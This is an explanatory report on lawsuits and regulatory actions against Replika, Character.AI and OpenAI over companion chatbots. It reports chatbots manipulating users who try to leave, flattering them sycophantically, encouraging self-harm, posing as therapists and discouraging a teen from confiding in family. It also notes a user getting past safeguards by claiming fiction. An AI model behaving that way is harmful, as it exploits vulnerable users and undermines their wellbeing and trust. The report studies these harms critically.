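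Luka had also failed to inform users properly. Its privacy policy was available only in English and did not make clear that the service was for adults or how long Luka kept data. In the policy, Luka asked users to accept the transfer of their data to the United States, but it told the authority that no transfer in the legal sense took place.

The third breach was the lack of age checks. Luka had added some by 2025, but the authority tested them and found them easy to get around. A child could register with a false date of birth and then enter the real one without losing access. Someone who failed the check could try again in a private browser window with another email address. If a user said they were under 18, the app only asked them to confirm that they were over 18.

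The authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, gave Luka 30 days to correct the remaining faults. The published decision omits the amount of the fine, but the authority's press release of 19 May 2025, *AI*, gives it as €5 million. Luka appealed, and in May 2026 the authority's website still described the appeal as pending. No ruling is publicly known.

The appeal may depend on which country's authority had the right to decide the case. Under the GDPR, a company with a base in the EU answers mainly to the authority in the country where it is based. Luka claimed to have a base in the Netherlands, but the Italian authority rejected the claim because Luka supplied neither a company name nor an address. ADVANT Nctm's *Why Did the Court of Rome Annul the Data Protection Authority’s Order* (2026) explains that in March 2026 the court annulled the authority's €15 million fine on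 OpenAI on jurisdictional grounds, without examining the alleged breaches. OpenAI had set up an Irish company by the time it was fined, so Luka's position looks weaker unless it can produce better evidence of its Dutch base.

Even if Luka wins against the authority, it may still have changed its product because of the authority's actions. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) makes this point about OpenAI, which added a privacy notice, an opt-out from training and age checks within weeks of a temporary Italian ban in 2023. Luka likewise made most of its changes after the first order, two years before the fine.

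### Acting without proof of harm

The authority could act this early because duties under the GDPR begin when a company starts to use personal data. Luka had to choose a legal basis, inform users and plan protection for children before anyone talked to the chatbot, and be able to prove that it had done so. The authority could establish the breaches from a privacy policy and a sign-up form. It mentioned foreign press reports linking the chatbot to self-harm, but it didn't have to show that Replika had caused any. The EU's ban on manipulation, by contrast, applies only where significant harm has occurred or is reasonably likely.

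Under this approach, a company can also comply without changing how its chatbot treats users. Luka could translate its privacy policy, state how long it keeps data and fix its age check, and Replika could still tell a lonely adult that her friends don't deserve her. The authority criticised replies that were unsuitable for vulnerable people in general, but its findings concern the protection of minors and set no standard for what a companion may tell an adult.

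The authority might have gone further under two parts of the GDPR. Article 9 gives special protection to data about matters such as health and sex life, which people often discuss with a companion. The 2023 order cited Article 9, and Luka replied that users who volunteer such details have explicitly consented to their use. That is doubtful, because telling a chatbot about one's depression is not the same as agreeing to what the company does with the information. The 2025 findings leave Article 9 out, so the authority never settled the point. The GDPR also requires companies to use data fairly, and using a person's confessions to keep them talking is arguably unfair, but the authority based its formal findings on lawfulness and transparency.

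The authority announced a second inquiry along with the fine, and this one relates more closely to what Replika says to users. Luka had explained that it improves its model using users' reactions to messages, such as "love" or "meaningless", their ratings of whole conversations as happy, neutral or sad, and snippets of the conversations themselves. Such feedback can train a companion to give the emotional responses that please people. The authority has asked Luka about its risk assessments, the types of data it uses and whether it anonymises them. The answers may determine whether Luka can lawfully use the ratings, but the authority could decide that without examining how the ratings affect what Replika says.

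### Replies to a goodbye

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, 2026) summarises an audit of popular apps and a series of experiments on what companions say when a user tries to leave. In the audit, a GPT model played the user, exchanged four messages with a companion and then said goodbye. The researchers did this 200 times on each of six apps. Two people then checked the replies for manipulation, such as guilt, pressure to answer a question, or role-play in which the companion physically stops the user from leaving.

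It appeared in 59% of replies from PolyBuzz, 57% from Talkie, 31% from Replika, 26.5% from Character.AI and 13.5% from Chai. These five apps averaged 37.4%. The sixth app, Flourish, which was designed for wellbeing, produced none, so a company can evidently build a companion that doesn't try to stop people from leaving.

The audit used a fairly broad definition of manipulation. The most common category was replies suggesting that the user was leaving too soon, which a friend might also say at the end of a pleasant evening. Excluding those replies, about a quarter of goodbyes on the five apps would still have received a manipulative response. The audit doesn't show whether the companies intended this behaviour or the models picked it up in training. A Replika spokesperson told *Wired* that the company designs its companion to let users log off easily and encourages breaks.

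To measure the effect on people, the researchers built a companion and had 1,161 American adults chat with it for 15 minutes. Participants then said goodbye, received one of six replies at random, and could leave or continue for up to ten minutes.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average time before leaving | Average further messages |
|---|---|---|
| A polite farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| A hint that it has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
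| Role-play of grabbing the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| A complaint about not getting an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| A plea that it needs the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

Every manipulative reply kept people in the conversation longer than the polite one did. Curiosity explained much of the hint's effect, while anger led people to send more messages after all five manipulative replies. Enjoyment did not explain the extra use. In a sample of participants who wrote back, three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave, many of them politely, as they might with a person.

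The team repeated the test of the hint with 1,160 people and found much the same effect after five minutes of conversation as after 15. There is no known independent replication. The experiments measured seconds and minutes with a companion that people had just met, so they do not show emotional dependence. The effect could be weaker in regular users who have learned to ignore the hint, or stronger in those who care about the companion.

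In a final experiment, 1,137 people read one of the exchanges and judged the company behind it. The plea and the grabbed arm made them more inclined to stop using the app and to think the company deserved to be sued. The hint did not, although it had kept people talking longest. Companies can therefore expect little backlash against the most effective tactic, and a regulator that relies on complaints may receive few about it. De Freitas adds that the hint arouses less curiosity in people who suspect manipulation, so warning users could help.

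### Loneliness and Luka's advertising

Some of the evidence that companions can relieve loneliness comes from the same researchers. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), De Freitas and colleagues randomly assigned people to different activities and found that talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. In another of their studies, people who used a companion over a week felt less lonely after using it. These benefits are real, particularly for someone with nobody to call, but a week is too short to show whether people go on to see their friends more often or less often.

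*Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples et al., 2024) reports a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika. About 3% said Replika had stopped their suicidal thoughts. Even a few such cases would matter a great deal, but the survey had no comparison group and relied on users' own accounts.

Evidence on longer use is less encouraging. Mills reports a Stanford study from August 2026 in which people who sought emotional support from Character.AI and had few offline contacts became lonelier over time. People whose lives were getting worse may have turned to the chatbot more, so the study does not prove that the chatbot made them lonelier. A controlled study of ChatGPT also found more loneliness among heavier users, but there too loneliness may have led to heavier use.

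In January 2025, three advocacy groups complained to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) that Luka's advertising went well beyond this evidence. Tech Justice Law Project's *TJLP, Young People's Alliance, and Encode File FTC Complaint* (2025) summarises the allegations. The groups accuse Luka of promising therapeutic benefits without clinical proof, misstating research and inventing testimonials, some of which displayed real people's social media handles. They also allege that Luka led users into unhealthy attachments by making Replika as human-like as possible, and that it aimed some advertisements at teenagers.

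The complaint relies on the federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. The allegations about advertising would be easier to prove than those about dependence, because deception can be unlawful even if nobody was hurt, while an unfairness case requires substantial injury or the likelihood of it. The loneliness studies might help Luka defend a claim that Replika makes people feel less alone, but Luka could not use them to defend a fake testimonial.

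The FTC is not known to have acted on the complaint, and it is not required to open a case when a group asks for one. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies to provide information about their companion chatbots, but Luka was not among them.

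## Character.AI: the Garcia lawsuit, the settlements and the bankruptcy

Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, was one of the seven companies that received the FTC's order. Users of the app talk to "Characters" that imitate celebrities, fictional people or professionals, and can build their own. Two former Google engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas (not the Harvard researcher Julian De Freitas), founded the company in 2021. In October 2024 a Florida mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google over the death of her son. Unlike the Italian authority in the Replika case, Garcia would have to prove that the app had caused harm.

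### What Garcia alleged

The following account comes from Garcia's complaint, as the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida summarised it in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025). No court tested these allegations at trial.

Sewell Setzer III began using the app in April 2023, when he was 14. He talked mostly to Characters based on *Game of Thrones*, and he wrote in his journal that he had fallen in love with one of them, Daenerys Targaryen, and could not go a day without her. The Character asked him to stay faithful to her. Some of his conversations on the app were sexual. Within a few months he was spending more time alone and had left his school basketball team. His parents took him to a therapist, who diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder. The therapist did not know about the app and blamed social media.

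In February 2024 his parents took away his phone. He found it five days later and told the Character he could come home to her right then, and the Character encouraged him to do so. He died by suicide shortly afterwards.

### The ruling, claim by claim

The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case. A judge deciding such a request assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a legal claim. On 20 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway dismissed one of Garcia's claims and allowed the rest, including wrongful death, to continue.

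| Claim | Defendants' main objection | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Product liability | The app is a service, not a product | Continues, for defects in the app's design |
| Failure to warn | Garcia did not say that she usually read warnings or restricted her son's technology | Continues |
| Negligence | The company had no special relationship with Sewell | Continues |
| Breach of a Florida law on sexual exploitation of children online | The complaint describes no simulated sexual activity | Continues |
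| Deceptive and unfair trade practices | No deception harmed Sewell | Continues |
| Unjust enrichment | Sewell received premium features for his subscription | Continues |
| Intentional infliction of emotional distress | The conduct was not outrageous and was not aimed at Garcia | Dismissed |

On negligence, Conway accepted that the company did not have custody of Sewell, as a hospital does of a patient. Custody is one of the usual grounds for a duty to prevent suicide. She still found a duty, because the complaint alleged that the defendants knew the app was risky, released it anyway and could control the risk.

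In her deception claim, Garcia alleged that Characters insisted they were real people and that some posed as licensed therapists. Conway noted that Garcia never claimed her son believed the therapist Characters held licences. But Garcia did allege that he thought Daenerys was real, which was enough to support the claim.

The only claim specifically about emotional harm failed. In Florida, such a claim requires "outrageous" conduct, which typically involves offensive physical contact, and the plaintiff must be either the target of that conduct or a witness to it. A chatbot can't touch anyone, and Garcia had not seen the conversations. If other Florida judges take the same view, this claim will be almost useless in chatbot cases, however cruel the replies.

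Conway also kept Google in the case. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed technology to the underlying model and supplied specialised computing, and that its own researchers had warned of the dangers of such models. Conway held that these allegations, if true, could make Google liable as a component maker and for knowingly assisting Character Technologies.

### Defects in the app and ideas within it

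Under strict product liability, an injured person can sue over a defective product without proving that its maker was careless. Courts do not usually count ideas, words or images as products, and they have rejected product liability claims over the content of video games and *Dungeons & Dragons* books. They are more willing to accept claims about how software works. In one case Conway cited, a pedestrian hit by a Lyft driver claimed that Lyft's app had distracted the driver, and a Florida court treated the app as a product.

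Garcia objected to both the app's content, in the form of sexual conversations and remarks about suicide, and its design. She alleged that the app did not confirm users' ages, had no way to report problems, gave Characters human mannerisms such as stuttering, and did not let users exclude indecent material. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of these alleged design faults. She therefore treated the app as a product to the extent that the claims arose from its defects "rather than ideas or expressions within the app".

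The defendants also argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred the entire case. Conway agreed that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech, but it still had to explain why a language model's output is speech. She thought it had offered little beyond comparisons with video games and social media. She drew on an opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett in a 2024 Supreme Court case about social media. Barrett reasoned that an algorithm designed to remove posts expressing a particular view carries out its designers' choice about expression, but that if they leave the decision to a language model, it is less clear that anyone has made such a choice. Conway thought Character.AI was closer to the second situation, and she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that its output was speech.

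*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case summary from the free-speech organisation FIRE, calls this analysis cursory and points out that the First Amendment has defeated similar claims against other media for decades. The criticism has some force, because the company was invoking its users' rights, and users may value a conversation whether or not a person chose the words. But Conway only postponed the question, and the company could have raised it again with more evidence.

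### A Character's opinion of a teenager's feelings

The distinction between design and ideas is easy to apply to age checks, which a company can add without changing what a Character says, but much harder to apply to what a Character tells a teenager to feel.

In December 2024 the law firms representing Garcia filed a similar complaint in Texas on behalf of two other minors, according to AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*. One of them, a 17-year-old, had complained to a chatbot that his parents limited his phone time. The chatbot allegedly replied that such things made it understand a little why some children kill their parents. This was an extreme emotion judgement because it treated murderous anger as an understandable response to a rule about phones.

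The company could argue that the reply was an opinion and, like the same line in a novel, not a defective product. The family could answer that no person wrote the line, that it came from a model the company had trained, and that training is part of design. Conway's reasoning would help the family. She counted the lack of a way to exclude indecent content as a design fault, so the lack of a filter for hostility towards parents might be one too.

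If courts took that argument far enough, however, every objectionable reply would count as a design defect, and the exception for ideas would protect nothing. A court would therefore need a limit, and could ask whether the company can fix the fault without deciding which opinions are acceptable. Age checks, time limits and links to crisis services would pass this test, but a rule about when a teenager may be angry with his parents would not.

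Barrett's reasoning also has the odd implication that the First Amendment might protect deliberate emotional norm-setting better than the accidental kind. If a chatbot approves of every grievance because the people who rated its replies happened to like approval, no one chose that message, so the company has a weaker argument that the output is speech. If the company had instead instructed the chatbot to teach users that anger is always healthy, the output would be closer to human expression.

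Even if the speech defence failed, a plaintiff suing for negligence or product liability would usually have to show an injury. A teenager who gradually comes to think his parents deserve contempt has probably not suffered one a court would recognise.

### The settlements

The Garcia case ended before any court decided these points. In January 2026 the parties told the court that they had agreed to settle, and Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation* confirms that Google and Character.AI settled several suits that month. The settled suits included the Texas case and others brought by families in Colorado and New York. The terms are not public. In October 2026 the court dismissed Garcia's case with prejudice, so she cannot bring the same claims again. No court found Character.AI, its founders or Google liable.

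Conway's order remains useful to other plaintiffs, including the families suing OpenAI over ChatGPT. But it is a preliminary ruling by one trial judge, and no other court has to follow it.

### Kentucky's lawsuit

On 8 January 2026, despite the settlements, Kentucky became the first state to sue Character.AI. Kentucky Lantern's *Kentucky attorney general’s lawsuit says AI company ‘preys’ on youth* (2026) reports that Attorney General Russell Coleman is suing under the state's consumer protection and data protection acts, among other laws, and wants a court to forbid further deceptive or unfair practices.

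In *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2026), Kentucky Attorney General Coleman accuses the company of promising that children's safety was a "top priority" while its chatbots encouraged self-harm, isolation and drug use and held sexual conversations with minors. Some Characters were based on characters from programmes for small children, such as *Bluey* and *Sesame Street*. Others called themselves psychologists or doctors and gave minors mental health advice. Coleman also alleges that the app lacked parental controls, effective age checks and adequate content filters.

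He names the founders as defendants and argues that they knew the risks. They had worked on a conversational model at Google, which declined to release it because of safety concerns. Shazeer later described Character.AI in an interview as an experimental science: "let's try this thing, and you know see what happens". The remark suggests that he was casual about testing on the public, though it doesn't prove that he expected children to be harmed.

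A consumer protection case suits this kind of evidence. Coleman can compare what the company promised with what the app did, and he probably does not need to prove that a particular conversation caused a particular injury. He also has less need to prove that the app is a product. The company can still raise a First Amendment defense, especially if Coleman asks the court to control what Characters say about feelings or relationships.

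In a new filing in October 2026, Coleman added more serious allegations that the chatbots sometimes advised users to injure, starve or kill themselves (Horwitz, 2026, *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges*). The company filed for bankruptcy four days later. Bankruptcy halts most lawsuits against a company, but a state can generally continue a case that enforces its consumer protection laws, though it would have to seek any money through the bankruptcy court.

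Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* presents the complaint as a template for other states. It also describes a December 2025 letter in which 42 attorneys general demanded that Character Technologies and other AI companies add safeguards against "sycophantic and delusional outputs". Age checks and filters for sexual content would not be enough to meet that demand, because it concerns how chatbots respond to users' beliefs and feelings.

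### Limits on minors

Until August 2024 the app was rated suitable for children aged 12 and over. In October 2025 the company announced it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by late November. It reduced their chat time in stages, starting with a limit of two hours a day, so they had more warning than Replika's users did in 2023. They could still use other features, including Stories, in which they set up scenes between Characters.

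In 2026 the company added more monitoring of conversations, a way to block other users, and more help for people who mention suicide or self-harm, according to Giella (2026) in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*.

There is little public evidence on whether these changes worked. Coleman alleges that children could get back into open-ended chats by entering a false date of birth, despite the company's age checks. If that is right, the limit mainly affected children who entered their real date of birth. But this allegation comes from an opponent in court, and nobody is known to have published a systematic test like the one the Italian authority ran on Replika. Even a perfect age check would leave adults with the same Characters, and it would not show whether the teenagers who lost access felt better or moved to another app.

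Some Characters also promised privacy that they could not guarantee. *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026) describes a filing in which the US Trustee, the part of the Justice Department that oversees bankruptcies, quotes a chatbot calling itself a "safe, confidential space". The filing puts average use at two hours a day. People were therefore confiding in the app at length, perhaps partly because some chatbots told them their conversations were confidential.

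### The bankruptcy and the auction

Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 protection in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating while a court supervises its reorganisation or sale. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and warned that it would shut down the platform if no suitable buyer came forward. The lawsuits evidently contributed, but the company did not say how much of its trouble they had caused.

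Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to Character.AI's intellectual property, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). A year earlier, Disney had demanded that the company remove Disney characters from the app, calling some of the chatbots dangerous to children. Stenlund's *Disney tog 66 av 86 anställda* (2026), citing Reuters, adds that Disney had already hired 66 of the company's 86 employees and that its licence does not cover the platform or users' chat histories.

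The company offered the platform separately. It chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which had existed for one day, as the opening bidder, with an offer of $10 million. The company tried to keep the bidder's backer secret, but the judge insisted on disclosure. The backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, according to *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026).

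Smirks and Pangs won the auction on 1 December. Character.AI values the bid at more than $32 million in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash portion at $24.7 million. The court must still approve the sale and has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December. If the court approves it, Character.AI expects to complete the sale around the end of the month.

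The company has asked to sell its assets free of existing claims, according to *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). On those terms, the new owner would get the app, and a family that sued over past conversations would generally have to seek compensation from what remained of the old company.

### Who gets the conversations

The platform holds chat histories from more than 21 million American accounts, about 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026) cites a statement from California's attorney general that each chat is linked to a user's profile and that the data includes risk scores for users the company had flagged. A buyer would therefore receive the company's assessments of some users along with their chats.

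Under American bankruptcy law, a company whose privacy policy forbids it to transfer personal data can't sell that data in breach of the policy unless an independent ombudsman has been appointed and the court approves the sale. Forty-two attorneys general say that Character Technologies told users it would never sell their data (Constantin, 2026, *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*), but the US Trustee found the policy "ambiguous" and thought it might permit some sales. The court ordered the appointment of an ombudsman at the states' request, and *Keeping Kids Safe* (Nguyen, 2026) reports that the role went to Lucy Thompson, a data privacy specialist. She advises the judge but can't block the sale herself.

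The states also proposed nine conditions for handling the data, but the company left all of them out of its draft contract (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*). The contract that Smirks and Pangs signed in November depended on a court order to move the chats without asking users for consent again. Rijo (2026) adds in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* that the contract's privacy promises would end once the sale closed.

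The company replies that it is selling a working app to a new operator, not selling data to a broker, and that users need their histories to carry on as before. It has also agreed to exclude the accounts of under-18s. This is a real concession, but a 14-year-old who gave an adult's date of birth is recorded as an adult, so that child's chats could still go to the buyer.

The buyer would also get the AI models. In *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, Jones (2026) argues that the company may have trained them on data it had no right to use, and wants the court to pause the sale until it knows whether this happened. If children's conversations helped to train a model, leaving their accounts out of the sale would not remove the conversations' influence on the model.

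Protecting users' privacy could conflict with preserving their attachments. If the judge required every user to agree before their chats moved, people who missed the email might lose a Character they had talked to for years. If the sale failed and the platform closed, everyone would lose theirs. Users can export their data or delete their accounts, but they can't continue a conversation with an exported transcript. A sale would not guarantee continuity, because the new owner could change the model or the price. Even without a change of owner, Replika's users grieved after an update.

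## ChatGPT and the lawsuits against OpenAI

Unlike Luka and Character Technologies, which sold companionship, OpenAI offers ChatGPT as a general-purpose chatbot. Most people use it for writing and practical advice, but many also tell it about their feelings. OpenAI had to withdraw a version of ChatGPT that was too eager to please. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published after the withdrawal, the company concedes that deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of a year earlier, had not been a primary focus.

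### The update OpenAI withdrew

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and, by OpenAI's account, also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI changed the model's written instructions late on 27 April to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

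The fault came from the stage of training in which developers adjust a model until its replies score well. OpenAI combines several scores, which it calls "reward signals", based on things such as whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, and whether it follows the Model Spec, the company's published guide to how its models should behave. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies.

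The weight given to each signal can change which reply scores higher. Suppose the worker whose manager cancelled a week of leave asks ChatGPT about it. ChatGPT could reply that the decision was unfair but the manager may have had a reason, or that anyone would be furious. With invented scores out of 10, the first reply might get 7 for quality and 4 for user approval, and the second 5 and 9. If approval makes up a tenth of the total, the first reply scores higher, by 6.7 to 5.4, but if approval makes up half, the second does, by 7 to 5.5.

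OpenAI believed that the new signal, combined with other changes to the model, had weakened the main signal that limited sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and published no experiment that tested the changes separately, so the ratings are a likely but unproven cause.

OpenAI had tested the update before release. Its automated tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and sided with the users. The user trial and the training signal both measured whether people liked the replies, so neither could show that people liked them for a bad reason.

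OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy to its launch process. It also promised to let problems of personality and behaviour block a release, give more weight to testers' impressions, and let some users try early versions. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That would help with users who tire of flattery, but less with those who still enjoy being told they are right a year later.

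The rollback removed one update but left GPT-4o in place. When OpenAI replaced the model with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users protested that the company brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers within days. Some of those who protested described a loss much like the one Replika's users had felt. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. No court has tested their allegations.

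According to the parents, Adam started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and was telling it about suicidal thoughts by November. ChatGPT encouraged him to think positively at first, but from January it gave him information about methods, and it later helped him draft a note. It repeatedly advised him to seek help, but it also told him that his family did not understand him the way it did, and discouraged him from confiding in his mother.

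The parents also say that OpenAI's monitoring software scored Adam's messages for signs of self-harm and flagged them many times. The suit alleges that the company let the conversations continue because it put engagement above his safety, according to Fortune (2025). The monitoring is a form of emotion inference. EU law and the Illinois therapy act restrict systems that infer people's emotions, but the parents object that OpenAI failed to act on what its system inferred. A company that infers despair and does nothing gives plaintiffs evidence that it knew. It could try to avoid creating that evidence by not monitoring messages, but a family could then call that careless.

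The complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI* makes seven claims. Four allege a defective design or a failure to warn, each under strict liability and negligence. The others are violation of California's Unfair Competition Law, wrongful death, and a survival action, which lets Adam Raine's estate pursue claims he could have brought. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains that under the design claim, ChatGPT's safety is judged against what an ordinary customer would expect.

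That test suits the worst of the alleged replies, since hardly anyone expects a chatbot they use for homework to assist with a suicide. It is harder to call a chatbot defective under the test for being sycophantic, because customers may expect it to be agreeable.

Adam died two weeks before OpenAI released the update it later withdrew, so that version cannot have contributed to his death. OpenAI's explanation may still help his parents, because the company wrote that it had discussed the risks of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while" and that user feedback can favour agreeable replies. The family would have to show when those discussions began and whether the earlier version had the same fault.

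OpenAI answered the suit in November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports the company's argument that Adam's full chat history shows ChatGPT did not cause his death. OpenAI says the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had shown serious risk factors, including suicidal thoughts, for several years before he used it. The company also says he found information about suicide elsewhere, got around safeguards by saying he was writing a character, and broke terms of use that forbid using ChatGPT for self-harm.

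The earlier suicidal thoughts are OpenAI's strongest argument on causation, because a jury would have to consider what might have happened without ChatGPT. But they do not settle the case, since a product can make an existing danger worse. The hundred referrals are also relevant, but their effect depends on what came next in each conversation. Advice to call a helpline may do little if the chatbot then presents itself as the only one who understands the user.

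The argument about terms of use is weaker. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, objected that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". OpenAI also knows that many users in crisis ignore the rule. A month before it answered the suit, it published figures showing more than a million such users a week.

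### The coordinated cases in California

On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy ordered that the Raine case be coordinated with eleven others. In a coordinated proceeding, one judge handles the shared legal questions and the exchange of evidence, while each case remains separate. San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) shows that OpenAI supported the request and Matthew Raine opposed it. The order froze all twelve cases pending the assignment of a judge to the joint proceeding (number 5431). No trial date or ruling on OpenAI's liability is publicly known.

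The original request covered eight cases. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists deaths in five of them, of people aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48. Three of the five were adults, whom an age check would not have protected. In the other three cases, the users survived and are suing over psychological harm.

The plaintiffs' lawyers allege in their petition that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to foster dependence. They cite a memory that stores intimate details, mannerisms that suggest empathy, sycophancy that mirrors and affirms users' emotions, a tendency to prolong conversations, and constant availability. Several of these features also make ChatGPT useful. A user with a long illness may be glad not to explain it again each evening, and a person awake at 4 a.m. may have nobody else to talk to. The plaintiffs will need to show that a safer design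 was possible, or that the combination of features was more dangerous than people could reasonably expect.

More suits followed on 14 October 2026. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old. His family's lawyers at Tech Justice Law say that he had no history of mental health problems, and that over three months ChatGPT led him, without prompting, into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering and death was freedom. If the family can prove this, OpenAI could not argue, as it did in the Raine case, that the danger existed before the chatbot. The alleged change in how he thought he should feel about being alive was also gradual, and a filter for explicit mentions of suicide might miss such a change until very late.

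The estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself, is suing OpenAI in federal court, while his mother's estate is suing in the California state proceeding. OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss the son's case or put it on hold. Seeborg refused in April 2026, finding "substantial doubt" that the state case would resolve the federal one, according to Courthouse News. The ruling was procedural and did not decide whether ChatGPT had caused any harm.

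### Florida and eight more states

State attorneys general can sue without building a case around one death. Florida's James Uthmeier sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) describes the suit as the first of its kind by a state. Uthmeier accuses OpenAI and Altman of marketing ChatGPT to the public, including children, while hiding serious risks and suppressing internal warnings.

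The complaint has ten counts, according to PPC Land. They include unfair, unconscionable and deceptive practices under Florida's consumer protection law, breaches of the federal law on children's online privacy, and negligence. EPIC, a privacy organisation, explains that Florida also wants the court to declare the sale of ChatGPT in the state a public nuisance, stop OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe, and restrict the company's use of minors' data.

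Sycophancy is central to the complaint. The Miami Herald reports Florida's allegation that OpenAI engineered ChatGPT to agree with users because longer conversations produce more data and more paid subscriptions. OpenAI's account of the withdrawn update supports only part of this allegation. The company acknowledges that training on approval made the model more agreeable, but says this was a mistake that it reversed within days. Florida would need internal documents or testimony to show that OpenAI wanted the model to agree with users in order to increase revenue.

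Over the summer, the parties disputed which court should hear the case. It moved to the federal court in Fort Pierce, where Florida argued that much of its complaint, such as the claims about safety warnings and product testing, was unrelated to the federal privacy law, according to WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026). In September the federal court decided it lacked jurisdiction and sent the case back to state court, according to Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026). Florida asked for a temporary injunction on 28 September, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). No decision on that request is publicly known.

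On 14 October Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI too, each in its own courts. In *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) find large identical passages in the eight complaints, and the states share the same outside lawyers. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of calling its products safe, trustworthy and reliable when they were harmful. Their examples include suicide, delusions, dangerous medical advice and bad tax advice.

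Arizona challenges ChatGPT's design as well as its marketing. According to Open Magazine's *When ChatGPT Becomes a Confidant*, the state alleges that OpenAI built ChatGPT to simulate compassion and prolong its use, and that the chatbot encouraged minors to disclose personal information while sometimes discouraging them from telling parents or friends.

A state can use the same features to argue that OpenAI deceived consumers or that it treated them unfairly:

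| Alleged feature | As evidence of deception | As evidence of unfairness |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | A chatbot that says what users want to hear is not "reliable" | Agreement keeps vulnerable users talking |
| Simulated compassion | It suggests concern that the software does not have | It draws out confidences, including from minors |
| Dependence | It contradicts promises of safety | It is a harm that users struggle to avoid once it develops |

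As in Kentucky's case against Character.AI, deception is probably the easier of the two to prove. OpenAI could reply that "safe" is too vague to count as a factual promise, or that it had itself told the public about sycophancy in May 2025. That disclosure would help OpenAI less with claims made before then, or with parents who never read the company's posts.

A state could bring a deception claim even over a chatbot that approves of every grievance without causing a crisis. If the company promised balanced advice and knew that its training rewarded agreement, the state could challenge the promise, but the company might then stop making it. An unfairness claim could force the company to change the chatbot's replies, but the state would again have difficulty identifying an injury.

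### OpenAI's defences

OpenAI responded publicly to the eight states by saying that it has safeguards and continues to strengthen them. It makes fuller arguments in the private suits. In federal litigation over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, it says that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that might have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. It is harder for OpenAI to argue that it could not foresee harm when a user has spent months describing his own despair.

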